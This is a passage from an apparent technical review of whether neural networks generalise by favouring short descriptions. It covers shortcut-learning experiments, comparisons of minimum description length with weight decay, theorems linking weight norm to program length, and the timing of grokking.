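- A column of 32 pixels along the right edge held a random pattern, the watermark. Each environment had its own bank of patterns, so a network that had memorized them could identify the environment and then read the label from the color. Larger banks made this harder to learn.

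One test compared color with shape. Three quarters of the images came from one environment, no labels were flipped and there was no watermark. Color then predicts 75% of the labels and has about 0.81 excess bits per label, while shape predicts all of them. The other test compared shape with watermarks. The environments were equally common, 15% of labels were flipped and each environment had 50 patterns. Shape then predicts at most 85% of the labels and has about 0.61 excess bits per label, while color and watermark together predict every label, including the flipped ones.

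The researchers estimated how many bits the model for each feature takes by training networks on data with all the other features randomly shuffled and applying prequential coding. They also included partly trained networks, since recognizing digits roughly takes fewer bits than recognizing them precisely. For each amount of data, the theory predicts that a network will use the feature whose model takes the fewest bits in total.

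They then trained ordinary networks, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, on datasets of many sizes that contained all the features. To find out which features a network relied on, they shuffled one feature among the test images and measured how much accuracy fell. They placed the switch at the dataset size where shuffling one feature began to lower accuracy more than shuffling the other.

In the first comparison, networks relied on color when data was scarce and on shape when it was plentiful. In the second, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate amounts of data, after which networks relied on the watermarks instead. Noisier colors made networks stop relying on color sooner, noisier labels made them stop relying on shape sooner, and larger banks of watermarks delayed the switch to watermarks. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 across all settings. However,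 the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts an abrupt switch because each of its candidate models uses only one type of feature.

The result is strong evidence that comparing description lengths predicts which feature a network will use. It is weaker evidence that networks favor short programs, because the models' description lengths were calculated from the learning curves of the same kind of network. In effect, the researchers used how quickly networks learn each feature alone to predict which one they use when several are available. That prediction could have failed, for example if networks had kept whatever feature they learned first.

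The tests also covered only small networks and simple images. Weight decay was 0.0001, whereas grokking experiments commonly use 1, and training stopped soon after the networks stopped improving. The networks' preference for simple features probably came mostly from their architecture and from gradient descent.

### Earlier work on shortcuts

Researchers described the problem long before they framed it as compression. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collected many examples of shortcuts. Image classifiers recognized cows on grass but not on a beach. The classifiers also labeled a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant, because they relied on texture more than shape.

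A classifier for pneumonia did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly poorly on those from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and combined this with that hospital's pneumonia rate. Like the watermarks, this is an environment cue, but it takes few bits to encode. When such cues take fewer bits than the rule and predict the labels at least as well, compression never favors the rule. Geirhos and colleagues also warned that even very large datasets usually contain many shortcuts.

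*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) describes two more cases. One network learned to tell planes from trucks in pictures with a small star pattern in one corner, and it relied only on the star. Another learned to detect lipstick from the pixels around the eyes.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured how strongly networks can prefer simple features. They joined pictures of a handwritten 0 or 1 to photographs of a car or truck, so that both halves predicted the label. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit. Shuffling the photographs had no effect on their answers, although one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. The compression view predicts this outcome for any amount of data, because a second feature allows no further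 compression once the first predicts every label. The preference can be overcome, since *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a method that gets networks to use the photographs.

A second experiment seems harder to reconcile with ideal compression. Shah and colleagues gave networks one simple feature that predicted 95% of the labels and several complex features that each predicted all of them. The networks used only the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy on new data. Yet the training set was large enough for the same networks to learn the complex features perfectly if the researchers removed the simple one.

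This need not contradict the account. The simple feature was uninformative for a tenth of the examples, so relying on it left only about 0.1 excess bits per label. If learning the complex features takes a certain number of labels when each supplies around one bit, those features improve compression only with roughly ten times as many labels. A dataset can therefore be large enough to teach a feature but too small for that feature to improve compression. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a similar result for a rule that depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds. An amount of data that is enough to learn this rule alone is not enough when a simpler shortcut is also present.

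The networks clearly did not compress well in one respect. Their accuracy on the training data was between 98% and 99.9%, above the 95% that the simple feature allows, so they had apparently memorized most of the exceptions. Memorizing them saved bits on their labels but added about as many bits to the model.

### Where training departs from ideal compression

An ideal compressor compares finished models, but gradient descent has to reach a model through many small changes. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks trained on images of textures often rely on a few broad patterns, although the many fine-grained ones predict better. It attributes this to networks learning the broad patterns first, which lowers the loss and leaves little gradient to strengthen anything else.

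*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for a simple linear model with one shortcut and one reliable feature. The shortcut dominates if

βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c

where βₛ and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the reliable feature in the input, and α is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. If they agree 90% of the time, the shortcut dominates once it is more than 1.25 times as strong. The number of examples does not appear in the condition, so more data of the same kind should not help this model, whereas the cost comparison predicts an eventual switch.

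A shortcut can even make the rule easier to learn. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers to predict whether the sum of a sequence of five numbers between 0 and 19 was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only the largest number. Each network was trained on 16,384 examples, but the researchers varied how often the shortcut gave the right answer. They counted a run as successful if the network at some point correctly classified all 2,048 test sequences, which were chosen so that the shortcut fails on them.

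The rule has its greatest advantage when the shortcut is right only half the time, saving a full bit per label, compared with about 0.47 bits when the shortcut is right 90% of the time. The smallest networks, with one layer and one attention head, fit this pattern. They found the rule in 33% of runs with the 50% shortcut and in none with the 90% shortcut. Networks with two layers and two heads showed the opposite pattern, finding the rule in no runs with the 50% shortcut and in 77% with the 90% shortcut.

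Chou and Hoang suggest that the larger networks learned the shortcut quickly and then had almost nothing left to learn from the examples it got right. On this account, the remaining tenth of the examples dominated the updates and pushed the networks toward the rule, and the extra layer gave them enough capacity to learn both the shortcut and the rule. The measured gradients fit this explanation, but the researchers did not test it with an intervention. The effect of network size also varied with the task. The larger networks found the rule in every run on an easier version, even when the shortcut was useless, but a one-layer network did best on a harder version.

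Their results show that a network may fail to find the most compact solution within a given training run (here 15,000 passes through the data), and that a shortcut can help the network find it. They do not refute the comparison used to identify which solution is most compact.

### Simplicity depends on the architecture

How much a feature adds to a model's complexity also depends on the network's building blocks. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the activation function, which each neuron applies to its summed inputs. The common choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, which biases networks toward smooth, simple functions. The researchers used an outer training loop to adjust the activation function's shape. For each candidate shape, they trained networks from scratch and measured the networks'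 performance on held-out data.

For classifying images, the search ended close to functions already in wide use, so the usual preference for simplicity is nearly optimal there, but it was suboptimal elsewhere. When networks had to output the class of the same images as a single number instead of choosing among categories, the learned functions clearly improved accuracy. On 16 tabular datasets, they closed the gap with decision trees, which usually outperform ordinary networks on such data. In tables, a small change in the input, such as moving to the next day of the week, can change the answer abruptly, and ReLU networks tend to smooth over such changes. The best level of complexity differed between datasets.

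The effect on modular addition was especially large. With an activation function adapted to the task, networks learned addition modulo 27 about ten times as fast as with ReLU, and grokking almost disappeared. The learned function resembled a sine wave, which suits a task that networks can solve by rotation. A single function optimized for 22 arithmetic tasks raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%. The same rule can therefore be simpler for one network to implement than for another, which shifts the crossover between approximation and rule.

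Teney and colleagues also trained networks on images that combined digits with photographs. ReLU networks used only the digits, while networks with a different activation function relied more on the photographs. But to find that function, the researchers needed validation images in which only the photographs predicted the label, information the training data did not contain. Even with that function, the networks came to rely mainly on the digits if trained long enough.

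Pretraining on other data may also change how many bits each feature takes to encode. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network already contains much of the structure a complex feature needs, so the feature takes fewer additional bits and becomes worth encoding with less data. The network could then learn the rule from less data. Pretraining could equally reduce the bits needed for environment cues, which would lower the upper end of the window.

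### Diverse training environments

A common reply to this view is that more varied training data makes shortcuts require too many bits. Variety can do this in two ways. It can make the shortcut less accurate, which raises its excess bits per label. If the background in the invented bird example had 0.10 excess bits per label instead of 0.05, the rule would overtake it at about 21,000 labels instead of 47,500. Variety can also increase the number of bits needed to describe a cue. If recognizing the reserves took 40,000 bits instead of 20,000, the upper crossover would move from 1.8 million labels to 3.8 million.

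Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied a case in which more varied training data makes the shortcut longer but no less accurate. A trigger symbol appears twice in a sequence, and the model has to repeat the symbol that followed its first occurrence. The general solution, an induction head, finds the earlier trigger and copies the next symbol. But every training sequence has as many irrelevant symbols before the first trigger as between the symbol to be copied and the second trigger. If that number is 3, the symbol to be copied is always at position 5 and the second trigger at position 9, so a model can learn to copy from position 5 whenever the second trigger is at position 9. This shortcut fails when the two gaps differ.

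The positional shortcut needs a separate link for every gap length, while the induction head works for all of them. Kawata and colleagues measure the variety of gaps with the ratio

R = max(q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ / ℓ)

where q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with gap ℓ. The ratio is 1 if every gap is 3, and about 0.27 if gaps from 3 to 8 are equally common. The researchers proved that a one-layer transformer learns the general solution if R is low enough and the shortcut if it is too high. The threshold is inversely proportional to the number of different trigger symbols, since the induction head needs a link for each of those. Roughly speaking, the general solution wins once it needs fewer links than the shortcut.

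The proof covers a simplified form of training with one large update to each set of weights. In experiments, three-layer transformers with ordinary training showed the same pattern, but with a less sharp transition. The required variety can also be hard to provide, because if the gaps start at 1, the range of lengths has to grow exponentially with the number of triggers. Longer gaps reduce the ratio much more efficiently, but longer sequences take more computation.

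Variety gives less protection if some combination of cues still predicts the labels better than the rule does. In the watermark experiment, the two environments were equally common, so color alone was useless, but networks still learned to combine it with the watermarks once they had enough data. A larger bank of patterns only delayed the switch. Balancing the data had a different drawback in Chou and Hoang's experiments, where most of the two-layer networks they tested never found the rule when the shortcut was right exactly as often as chance.

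Combining many datasets doesn't necessarily produce the right kind of variety either. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) proves that shortcuts can arise when the individual datasets in a robot's training collection have little variety or differ too much from one another. For example, if each dataset shows one task in one setting, the background identifies the task. Adding another such dataset increases the collection's overall variety but leaves that correlation intact.

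## The view that ordinary training does not minimize description length

Both earlier views assume that training favors short descriptions, at least roughly, but they disagree about whether the shortest adequate description is the true rule. Abudy and colleagues question that assumption, because a penalty on the size of weights does not necessarily limit how much information they contain.

A penalty on the size of a weight does not limit how much information the weight holds. The weight 0.02234, or 1117/50,000, takes many more digits to write as a fraction than 0.1, or 1/10, yet its square is about twenty times smaller. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) gives a more extreme example, which uses an old method for packing a list of zeros and ones into a single number. The first item contributes 1/4 if it is a zero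 and 3/4 if it is a one, the second contributes 1/16 or 3/16, and so on. The list 1, 0, 1 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64, or about 0.86. The number stays below 1 however long the list is, so the penalty stays small while the information keeps growing.

The original method stores the number in a neuron's activity, not in a weight. Lan and colleagues admit that gradient descent would probably never reach such finely tuned weights, but their claim is about the objective that training minimizes. A better optimizer might find such weights, and a penalty on their size would not discourage them.

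### Weights as fractions

Penalizing information directly requires a way to count the bits in a network. In 2021, Lan and colleagues encoded every weight of their recurrent networks as a fraction, and the later studies kept this code. The code for a whole number has a one for each of its binary digits, then a zero, then the digits themselves. The ones and the zero show where the number ends. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so its code is 1110101. A weight takes one bit for its sign plus the codes for its numerator and denominator, so 2/5 takes 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 bits.

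| Weight | Fraction | Bits | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1/10 | 13 | 0.01 |
| 0.02234 | 1117/50,000 | 57 | 0.0005 |
| 127 | 127/1 | 19 | 16,129 |

A penalty on squared size is largest for 127 and smallest for 0.02234 among the weights in the table, but 0.02234 takes three times as many bits to encode as 127.

The description of a network also covers its units, its connections and each unit's activation function. In the 2021 code, a linear function adds no bits, while a function that jumps from 0 to 1 adds 8. As with the choice of programming language, a different code would rank some networks differently. Training then minimizes the bits for the network plus the bits for the data.

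### Evolving networks

Gradient descent cannot minimize this total because a tiny change to a weight can turn a short fraction into a long one, which makes the number of bits jump. Lan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead. It started with 125,000 random networks in 250 groups. At each step it drew two networks from a group, removed the one with the longer total description and added a mutated copy of the other. A mutation could add or remove a unit or a connection, alter a fraction, or change an activation function. Networks occasionally moved between groups, and the process ran for 25,000 generations.

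Most of the tasks were formal languages, sets of strings that follow exact rules. In one, every string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The network reads a string one symbol at a time and predicts the next. From 500 examples, none with more than 22 a's, the search found a network with a single counter. Each a adds 2 to the counter, and a constant input subtracts 1 at every step. The counter therefore rises by 1 for each a, falls by 1 for each b, and reaches zero exactly when the string should end, however long the string is.

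For comparison, the researchers used gradient descent to train 84 configurations of standard recurrent networks, which also process a sequence one item at a time. Some had an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, or an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of their squares and corresponds to weight decay. None reached 100% test accuracy on any task, although the best exceeded 99% on the simpler languages. However, these networks differed from the ones they were compared with in architecture and search method as well as in penalty.

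### An exact network with large weights

The 2024 study held the architecture fixed, using an LSTM, a common recurrent network with gates that control what its memory stores and forgets. Lan and colleagues set the weights of a very small LSTM by hand so that its memory counts the unmatched a's, which makes it correct for strings of any length. They also trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations. The best one was trained on strings with up to 21 a's and was correct up to 72. At 73, it began to accept strings with one b missing.

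The exact, hand-built network and the best trained network fit the training data equally well, so the penalty determines which has the lower total loss. With an L2 penalty at a coefficient of 1, the lowest loss in the region around the exact network was about 372,000, compared with 420 around the trained one. The difference comes from the gates, whose functions approach 0 and 1 without reaching them. The exact network relies on weights of 127 and more to get close enough for reliable counting. These weights are large but take few bits to encode, and under MDL the exact network's total was about 3,900, compared with about 5,900 for the trained one.

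This is clear evidence that an L2 penalty can rank an exact solution far below an approximation, but weaker evidence that MDL would find the exact solution. Gradient descent leaves weights with arbitrary decimals, which the researchers converted to fractions with denominators up to 1,000. Part of the trained network's description length may therefore come from digits that hardly affect its output.

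Lan and colleagues also compared the exact network with nearby ones by moving its weights in two random directions. Under MDL, the exact network had the lowest total in the region, while under L1 and L2 other networks did better. But almost any random change turns short fractions into long ones, so a wrong network with round weights would probably also have the lowest MDL total in its own region. They acknowledge that they could not search all possible weights, and that exact networks with good L1 or L2 scores may exist elsewhere.

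### Searches that start from the exact network

Abudy and colleagues tested whether a genetic search that started with an exact network would keep it. They used six languages, each with an exact network that earlier searches had found or researchers had built by hand. In the first experiment, they placed one copy of the exact network in the starting population and ran the search under four objectives: MDL, L1, L2, and fit to the data alone with a cap on network size. Under an objective that suits the task, the search should keep the exact network or replace it with one at least as good.

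The test sets contained every string up to a certain length, weighted by its probability in the language. The test gap is the percentage of extra bits a network needs for these strings, compared with the true probabilities. For matched parentheses, the gaps were 0.1% under MDL, 7.5% under L1, 10.7% under L2 and 15.1% with no penalty.

The network that the search chose under MDL took 113 bits to encode, the same as the exact network. The one it chose under L2 took 1,140 bits and saved only 65 bits on the training data, so its total description length was greater. The L1, L2 and unpenalized networks also gave zero probability to symbols that could come next. Such a symbol would take infinitely many bits to encode, so the researchers replaced each zero with a probability of one in ten billion, which takes 33 bits. The exact size of the gaps between the networks depends partly on that choice.

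A second experiment fixed the architecture to that of the exact network and let the search change only the weights and biases. The table gives the test gap in percent for both experiments, with the free architecture first.

| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 11.4 / 0.1 | 13.0 / 0.2 |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 3.2 / 0.0 | 0.6 / 0.1 |
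| Matched parentheses | 0.1 / 0.1 | 7.5 / 1.1 | 10.7 / 1.2 | 15.1 / 1.3 |
| Matched parentheses and brackets | 2.0 / 0.0 | 16.1 / 2.8 | 21.3 / 11.2 | 12.5 / 19.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 0.4 | 1.4 / 5.1 | 7.0 / 21.3 |
| Small fragment of English | 2.0 / 0.8 | 12.6 / 12.7 | 21.0 / 39.3 | 39.4 / 38.4 |

When the architecture was fixed, the gaps almost disappeared for the first three languages, which require only counting. Much of the harm in the first experiment therefore came from extra units and connections, which L1 and L2 penalize only through their weights. The other three languages need larger networks, and the L2 gap shrank for one of them and grew for the other two.

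A network can have a small gap without being exact. In the language of a's and b's, fewer than one string in a thousand has more than 20 a's, so failing on all of these barely affects a network's weighted score. The L1 network for this language gave zero probability to at least one correct symbol, yet its gap was only 0.2%. For parentheses, the test strings had at most 10 symbols, although training strings could have up to 200. The tests mostly measure how closely a network matches the probabilities of common strings, and much less whether it handles unusually long ones.

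### Whether the penalties chose small weights full of information

The results for the language of equal numbers of a's and b's fit the argument about size and information well. With a free architecture, the network chosen under L2 had squared weights that summed to 2.92, compared with 15 for the exact network. But describing it took 600 bits, compared with 139 for the exact network, and its test gap was 11.4%. In four of the six languages, the L2 search ended with a network that had smaller weights but a longer description than the exact one.

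The result on matched parentheses does not fit the argument. The squared weights of the L2 network added up to 24.7, compared with 15 for the exact network, so small weights cannot explain why the search selected it. It fit the training data better by 65 bits, and at a coefficient of 1 its additional penalty was only about 10. With any coefficient above 7, the exact network would have ranked ahead of this one, although some other wrong network might then have won. The failure therefore comes at least partly from a penalty that was too weak, and the experiment does not separate this from the effect of penalizing the wrong quantity.

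A third experiment used gradient descent, starting from exact or nearly exact weights. It tested L1, L2 and no penalty, but not MDL, which has no usable gradient. All the networks moved away from the starting solution. For matched parentheses, the gap rose from 0.8% to 1.0% without a penalty, 5.0% with L1 and 4.4% with L2. Both penalties were also strong enough here to worsen the fit to the training data.

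The description of the weights grew from 148 bits to around 4,900, with or without a penalty, because gradient updates replace short fractions with long decimals. Many of those digits may not matter, and the relative measure that Yang and colleagues use can give a much lower figure than counting digits.

Abudy and colleagues conclude that the training objective is flawed, and that gradient descent may generalize only because it minimizes that objective imperfectly. Their experiments support this for small networks trained on a few hundred strings, with one random seed per condition, but not for every task. Weight decay led networks to the rule for modular addition even when a third of the training answers were false. Networks can implement that rule with small weights, but an LSTM needs large weights to count exactly. Whether a penalty on weight size favors a rule seems to depend on how large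 the weights must be for the architecture to implement it.

### A shorter network that is not exact

The strings of matched parentheses and brackets provide evidence against MDL as a route to the rule. A counter is not enough for this language, because the network has to store whether it last opened a parenthesis or a bracket. The exact network, which Lan and colleagues designed by hand in 2021, stores this in a single whole number. It multiplies the number by 3, then adds 1 to open a bracket or 2 to open a parenthesis. After a parenthesis and then a bracket, the number is 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. Dividing 7 by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, so a bracket has to close first. The quotient, 2, stands for the parenthesis that is still open.

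This network takes 579 bits. With a free architecture, the search under MDL replaced it with a network of 327 bits that needed about 9 more bits to encode the training data and was 2.0% worse than the optimum on the test set. The total description was about 243 bits shorter, so the replacement was correct by the MDL criterion. When data is scarce, even a perfect measure of description length can lead from a rule to an approximation, as the two-part cost comparison of Marty and colleagues predicts. In the fragment of English, the search likewise replaced an exact network of 870 bits with one of 414 bits that gave zero probability to at least one correct word.

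These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that MDL selects perfect solutions over approximations. They also suggest how much data it would take for the exact network to have the lower total description length. The training set had about 500 strings, so the shorter network needed around 0.018 more bits per string than the exact one, and its total would become the larger after roughly 14,000 strings. On the test set it needed about 0.046 more bits per string, which would lower that number to about 5,500.

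A shorter exact network may also exist. When the search could change only the weights, it found a 490-bit version of the original that scored just as well on the training and test data. That is still 163 bits longer than the approximation. An exact network would need to be about 335 bits or less to beat the approximation on the same training set, and nobody has shown whether that is possible.

The genetic search could easily miss such a network. In 2021, Lan and colleagues ran it on 20,000 strings of this language without giving it the hand-built network. With that much data, the exact, hand-built network had the shorter description, with a total of 147,804 bits, but the search ended with a network that totaled 148,497. The researchers suspect that this kind of memory is useful only when complete, so partial versions bring no advantage that could guide the search.

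The same study contains a milder case of MDL favoring an approximation. On the task with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, the network with the lowest total description length on the larger training set was 97.6% accurate on new strings, although another run had found an exact solution. The researchers accept that MDL can overfit when a sample is unrepresentative.

### A theorem linking weight norm to program length

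The argument against weight decay depends on weights that can hold many digits. Musat proves that if precision is fixed, the smallest possible weight norm does track program length. Let K be the Kolmogorov complexity of a function, θ the weights of a network that computes it, and δ the step between allowed weight values. Then

min ‖θ‖² / δ² ~ K / log₂ K

where the minimum covers all networks that compute the function, and the sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows.

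Half of the proof turns any network with few nonzero weights into a short program. Suppose the network has m nonzero weights. Each has a size of at least δ, so the left side of the formula is at least m. After deleting neurons that receive no input, at most about m neurons remain, so a weight's position within its row takes about log₂ m bits. A list of the nonzero weights then takes roughly m log₂ m bits, and a fixed program can read the list and run the network. With 65,536 nonzero weights, for example, each position takes 16 bits, for a total of 1,048,576 bits.

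The other half turns a program into a network. Musat stores the program in a large weight matrix whose nonzero entries all have the smallest allowed size, so the information lies in their positions. A small circuit reads the matrix one entry at a time and copies the program into the network's working memory. A fixed set of weights then imitates a general-purpose computer and runs the program. For long programs, the matrix needs about K / log₂ K nonzero entries, and the other parts become negligible.

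For a program of 1,048,576 bits (128 kilobytes), the base-2 logarithm of the length is 20, so the formula gives 1,048,576 / 20, or about 52,429. If the only allowed weights are −1, 0 and 1, this is the number of nonzero weights, and the weight norm is its square root, about 229.

The formula is exact only in the limit, and real values approach it slowly. With the matrix dimensions the proof prescribes, storing and reading this program takes about 415,000 nonzero weights, eight times as many as the formula gives. Those dimensions do not work for programs shorter than 65,536 bits. The rule for modular addition (about 700 bits) and the lookup table for its training sums (about 12,400 bits) are both shorter than that, so the theorem does not establish which of them needs the smaller norm. A more compact construction might cover such short programs, but the proof does not include one.

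### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to looped transformers, which run the same block of layers repeatedly and add to their working memory at each step. This lets them carry out any computation, given enough steps. The theorem does not cover networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers once, because those networks cannot carry out every computation.

Constant precision is the assumption that matters most for the dispute. With a fixed step δ, no nonzero weight can be smaller than δ, and each weight can take only a limited number of values. This rules out the tiny weights with many digits that the objection relies on. The assumption fits ordinary training only partly. Computers do limit precision, but the floating-point numbers used in ordinary training have finer steps near zero, so a very small weight can hold as many significant digits as a large one.

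The result also concerns the best possible network, and Musat does not say whether training reaches it. The strength of the penalty has to match the task. For a total description of about a million bits, each nonzero weight of the smallest size should add a penalty equal to about 20 bits of data. Under these conditions, the network that minimizes loss plus penalty has a total description length whose ratio to the shortest possible total approaches 1, but it may compute a different function from the shortest description.

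If the shortest possible description is a million bits, a learner that comes within 1% of it can still use 10,000 extra bits, far more than many rules take to describe. *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression* (2026) examines prediction when a learner only approximately minimizes description length. If the learner is always within a fixed number of bits of the optimum, and the model's length has at least its normal weight in the total, the squared prediction errors have a finite sum even over an endless sequence. If the learner is only within a fixed percentage of the optimum, a finite sum is not guaranteed for every such learner, whatever the weight on the model's length.

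Musat also derives a guarantee from the weight norm itself. If a network fits all its training examples, then with high probability its error rate on new ones is below roughly its description length in bits divided by the number of training examples. A network with a million-bit description would need ten million examples for a bound of about 10%. The guarantee covers only new inputs from the same source as the training data, so it does not distinguish a rule from an approximation that fails on other inputs.

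The theorem does not extend easily from the best network to random ones. Musat shows that among very wide looped networks with independently drawn weights, either almost none have a small norm or almost none ever produce any output. Mingard and colleagues' evidence that random networks favor simple functions came from networks without loops.

### Circuit size instead of program length

For networks that run once, *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) proves a related result about circuits built from AND, OR and NOT operations. A circuit's size is its number of operations, so it depends on the amount of computation as well as the length of the instructions. A short program that repeats a step a million times can need a very large circuit. The smallest circuit is therefore a poor substitute for the shortest program when running time far exceeds program length.

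The networks are ResNets, in which each layer adds a correction to the output of the one before. Jacot does not use the ordinary weight norm. In a simplified form, the measure is

R = Σ |θᵢ| · ‖∂f/∂θᵢ‖

where |θᵢ| is the size of a weight and ‖∂f/∂θᵢ‖ measures how strongly the network's output f responds to a change in it. A small weight with a large effect on the output can therefore count heavily. This partly answers the objection about hidden digits, because a network that uses the distant digits of a weight has to amplify tiny differences in it, which makes its output very sensitive to that weight.

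Pruning connects R to circuit size. If R is small, one can remove most connections at random and scale up the rest without changing the output much. Keeping about R²/ε² connections is enough for an error of ε, and a circuit of similar size can reproduce the pruned network. Conversely, Jacot shows how to combine small circuits into a ResNet with low complexity. The rigorous proof needs a more complicated measure than R and requires the function to be reasonably smooth.

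Minimizing the measure guarantees only a circuit whose size is at most about the square of the smallest possible size. If 1,000 operations are enough, the resulting circuit could use a million. Jacot suspects that the gap is smaller for functions whose intermediate steps are smooth.

The result covers functions that are hard to approximate, for which halving the error takes more than four times as many operations. In this range, averaging functions with small circuits gives another function with a fairly small circuit. This property could help gradient methods avoid poor solutions, but proving that gradient descent finds a nearly smallest circuit is left to future work. The theorem supports a link between some weight penalties and simplicity, but it does not show that ordinary weight decay favors simplicity, because weight decay uses a different measure.

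### A description length that gradient descent can use

The fraction code has no gradient, a practical obstacle that Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) address in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*. They prove that transformers can have training objectives whose minimum comes within a constant number of bits of the best achievable total as the limits on the transformer's time and memory grow. The constant does not depend on the data. This additive guarantee is stronger than one about a ratio, although the constant may be large compared with a small dataset.

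One of these objectives is differentiable. It gives each weight a range of probable values instead of a single number, and penalizes the difference between that range and a distribution shared by a group of weights. A weight that can vary widely without harming the predictions needs little precision, so it takes few bits to encode. The shared distribution can have several narrow peaks, so weights that cluster around a few common values also take few bits. Unlike weight decay, the objective therefore penalizes unnecessary precision.

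The researchers tested it on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. They set up one transformer by hand with a compact exact solution and started others from random weights. All reached 100% accuracy on the training strings. The last column shows their accuracy on longer strings.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the model | Accuracy on longer strings |
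|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit to the data only | Not measured | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% |

The exact solution scores far better on the objective, with less than a three-thousandth of the model bits and a better fit to the training data. Gradient descent from random weights did not come close to it. The search for a bracket network settled on a 327-bit approximation with a shorter description than the rule, whereas here the optimizer got stuck at an approximation with a very long description.

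To find out why, Shaw and colleagues trained a two-layer network to reproduce its input. Training from random starting weights again produced a much longer description than setting the weights by hand. The shared distribution had collapsed into a single peak, while the hand-made solution used several narrow ones. With one peak, the weights could not cluster around different values without lengthening the description. Shaw and colleagues suggest optimizers that prevent this collapse, or a different objective with the same guarantee. Abudy's group may be right that ordinary training minimizes the wrong quantity, but on parity a better objective was not enough for gradient descent to find the rule.

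## Whether weight decay causes grokking or only sets its timing

Networks usually grok sooner with weight decay than without it, and their weight norm usually falls as accuracy on new inputs rises. If the falling norm produces the general solution, grokking is good evidence that compression drives generalization. The evidence is weaker if the norm affects only when the solution appears, and weaker still if the fall only accompanies the solution.

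### Drifting along the set of perfect fits

In a large network, the weight settings that fit the training data perfectly usually form a continuous surface in the space of all possible weights. Moving along this surface can change the network's answers to new inputs but not to the training examples.

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) proved in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* that training with very small weight decay has two phases in this situation. At first, the weights move almost as they would without decay and quickly reach the surface. They then drift along it toward a smaller norm, over a time proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the decay.

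Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, illustrates the drift with a two-weight model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained only on 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example perfectly. Starting from (−1, 1), the weights reach about (0, 2) within 10 steps. The model now doubles the second number, which is right for 1 + 1 but gives 2 for 3 + 1. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moves the weights to about (1, 1), and the model adds correctly.

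The loss cannot cause this drift along the surface because its gradient points straight toward the surface. Musat proved this for smooth networks with squared error, in the limit of very small decay. The loss keeps the weights close to the surface, while decay moves them along it in the direction that reduces their norm fastest. In small networks trained on modular addition, the actual updates matched this direction most closely during the period when the networks generalized.

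Boursier and colleagues trained a model to complete a 20 × 20 table of numbers from half of its entries. The table had rank 3, meaning every row was a combination of the same three rows. The model soon found a table that matched the visible entries, but it had a much higher rank and was wrong elsewhere. Reaching the true table took about 10,000 times as long. The model stored its table as the product of two smaller ones, and for such products a smaller weight norm favors a lower rank.

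The proof concerns only how the weights move, and Boursier and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee better answers to new inputs. In the two-weight model, for example, if the true rule were "double the second number", the model would learn it within 10 steps, and weight decay would then replace it with addition. The drift leads to the true rule only if that rule's weights have a smaller norm than those of the other perfect fits nearby.

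The proof also assumes that the weights would settle without weight decay. In classification with cross-entropy loss they keep growing, so the result does not strictly cover the usual grokking experiments, although the weights in those experiments often behave similarly to those in the proof.

### The delay law

In the two-weight model, decay removes the same fraction of the remaining distance to (1, 1) at every step. The time needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the starting distance. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive a similar law for the wait between memorization and generalization:

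delay ≈ ln(V_mem / V_post) / (2ηλ)

V_mem is the squared weight norm when the network has memorized its training data, V_post is the squared norm after it has generalized, and η is the learning rate. The formula contains a 2 because each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, and so the squared norm by about 1 − 2ηλ. The theorem determines the delay only up to a constant factor.

For addition modulo 97, the squared norm averaged 4,297 at memorization and 307 after generalization, a ratio of 14, whose natural logarithm is 2.64. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1, the formula gives a predicted delay of 2.64 / 0.002, or 1,320 steps. The measured delay was 950 steps. If the norms stayed the same, halving the decay would double the predicted delay. Doubling the ratio would add only about 350 steps to it.

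Truong and colleagues tested the law in 293 runs, of which 258 used modular addition, 20 used modular multiplication and 15 used sparse parity. In sparse parity, the answer depends on whether an odd number of a few relevant bits are ones, and the network has to find out which bits matter. Several results supported the law:

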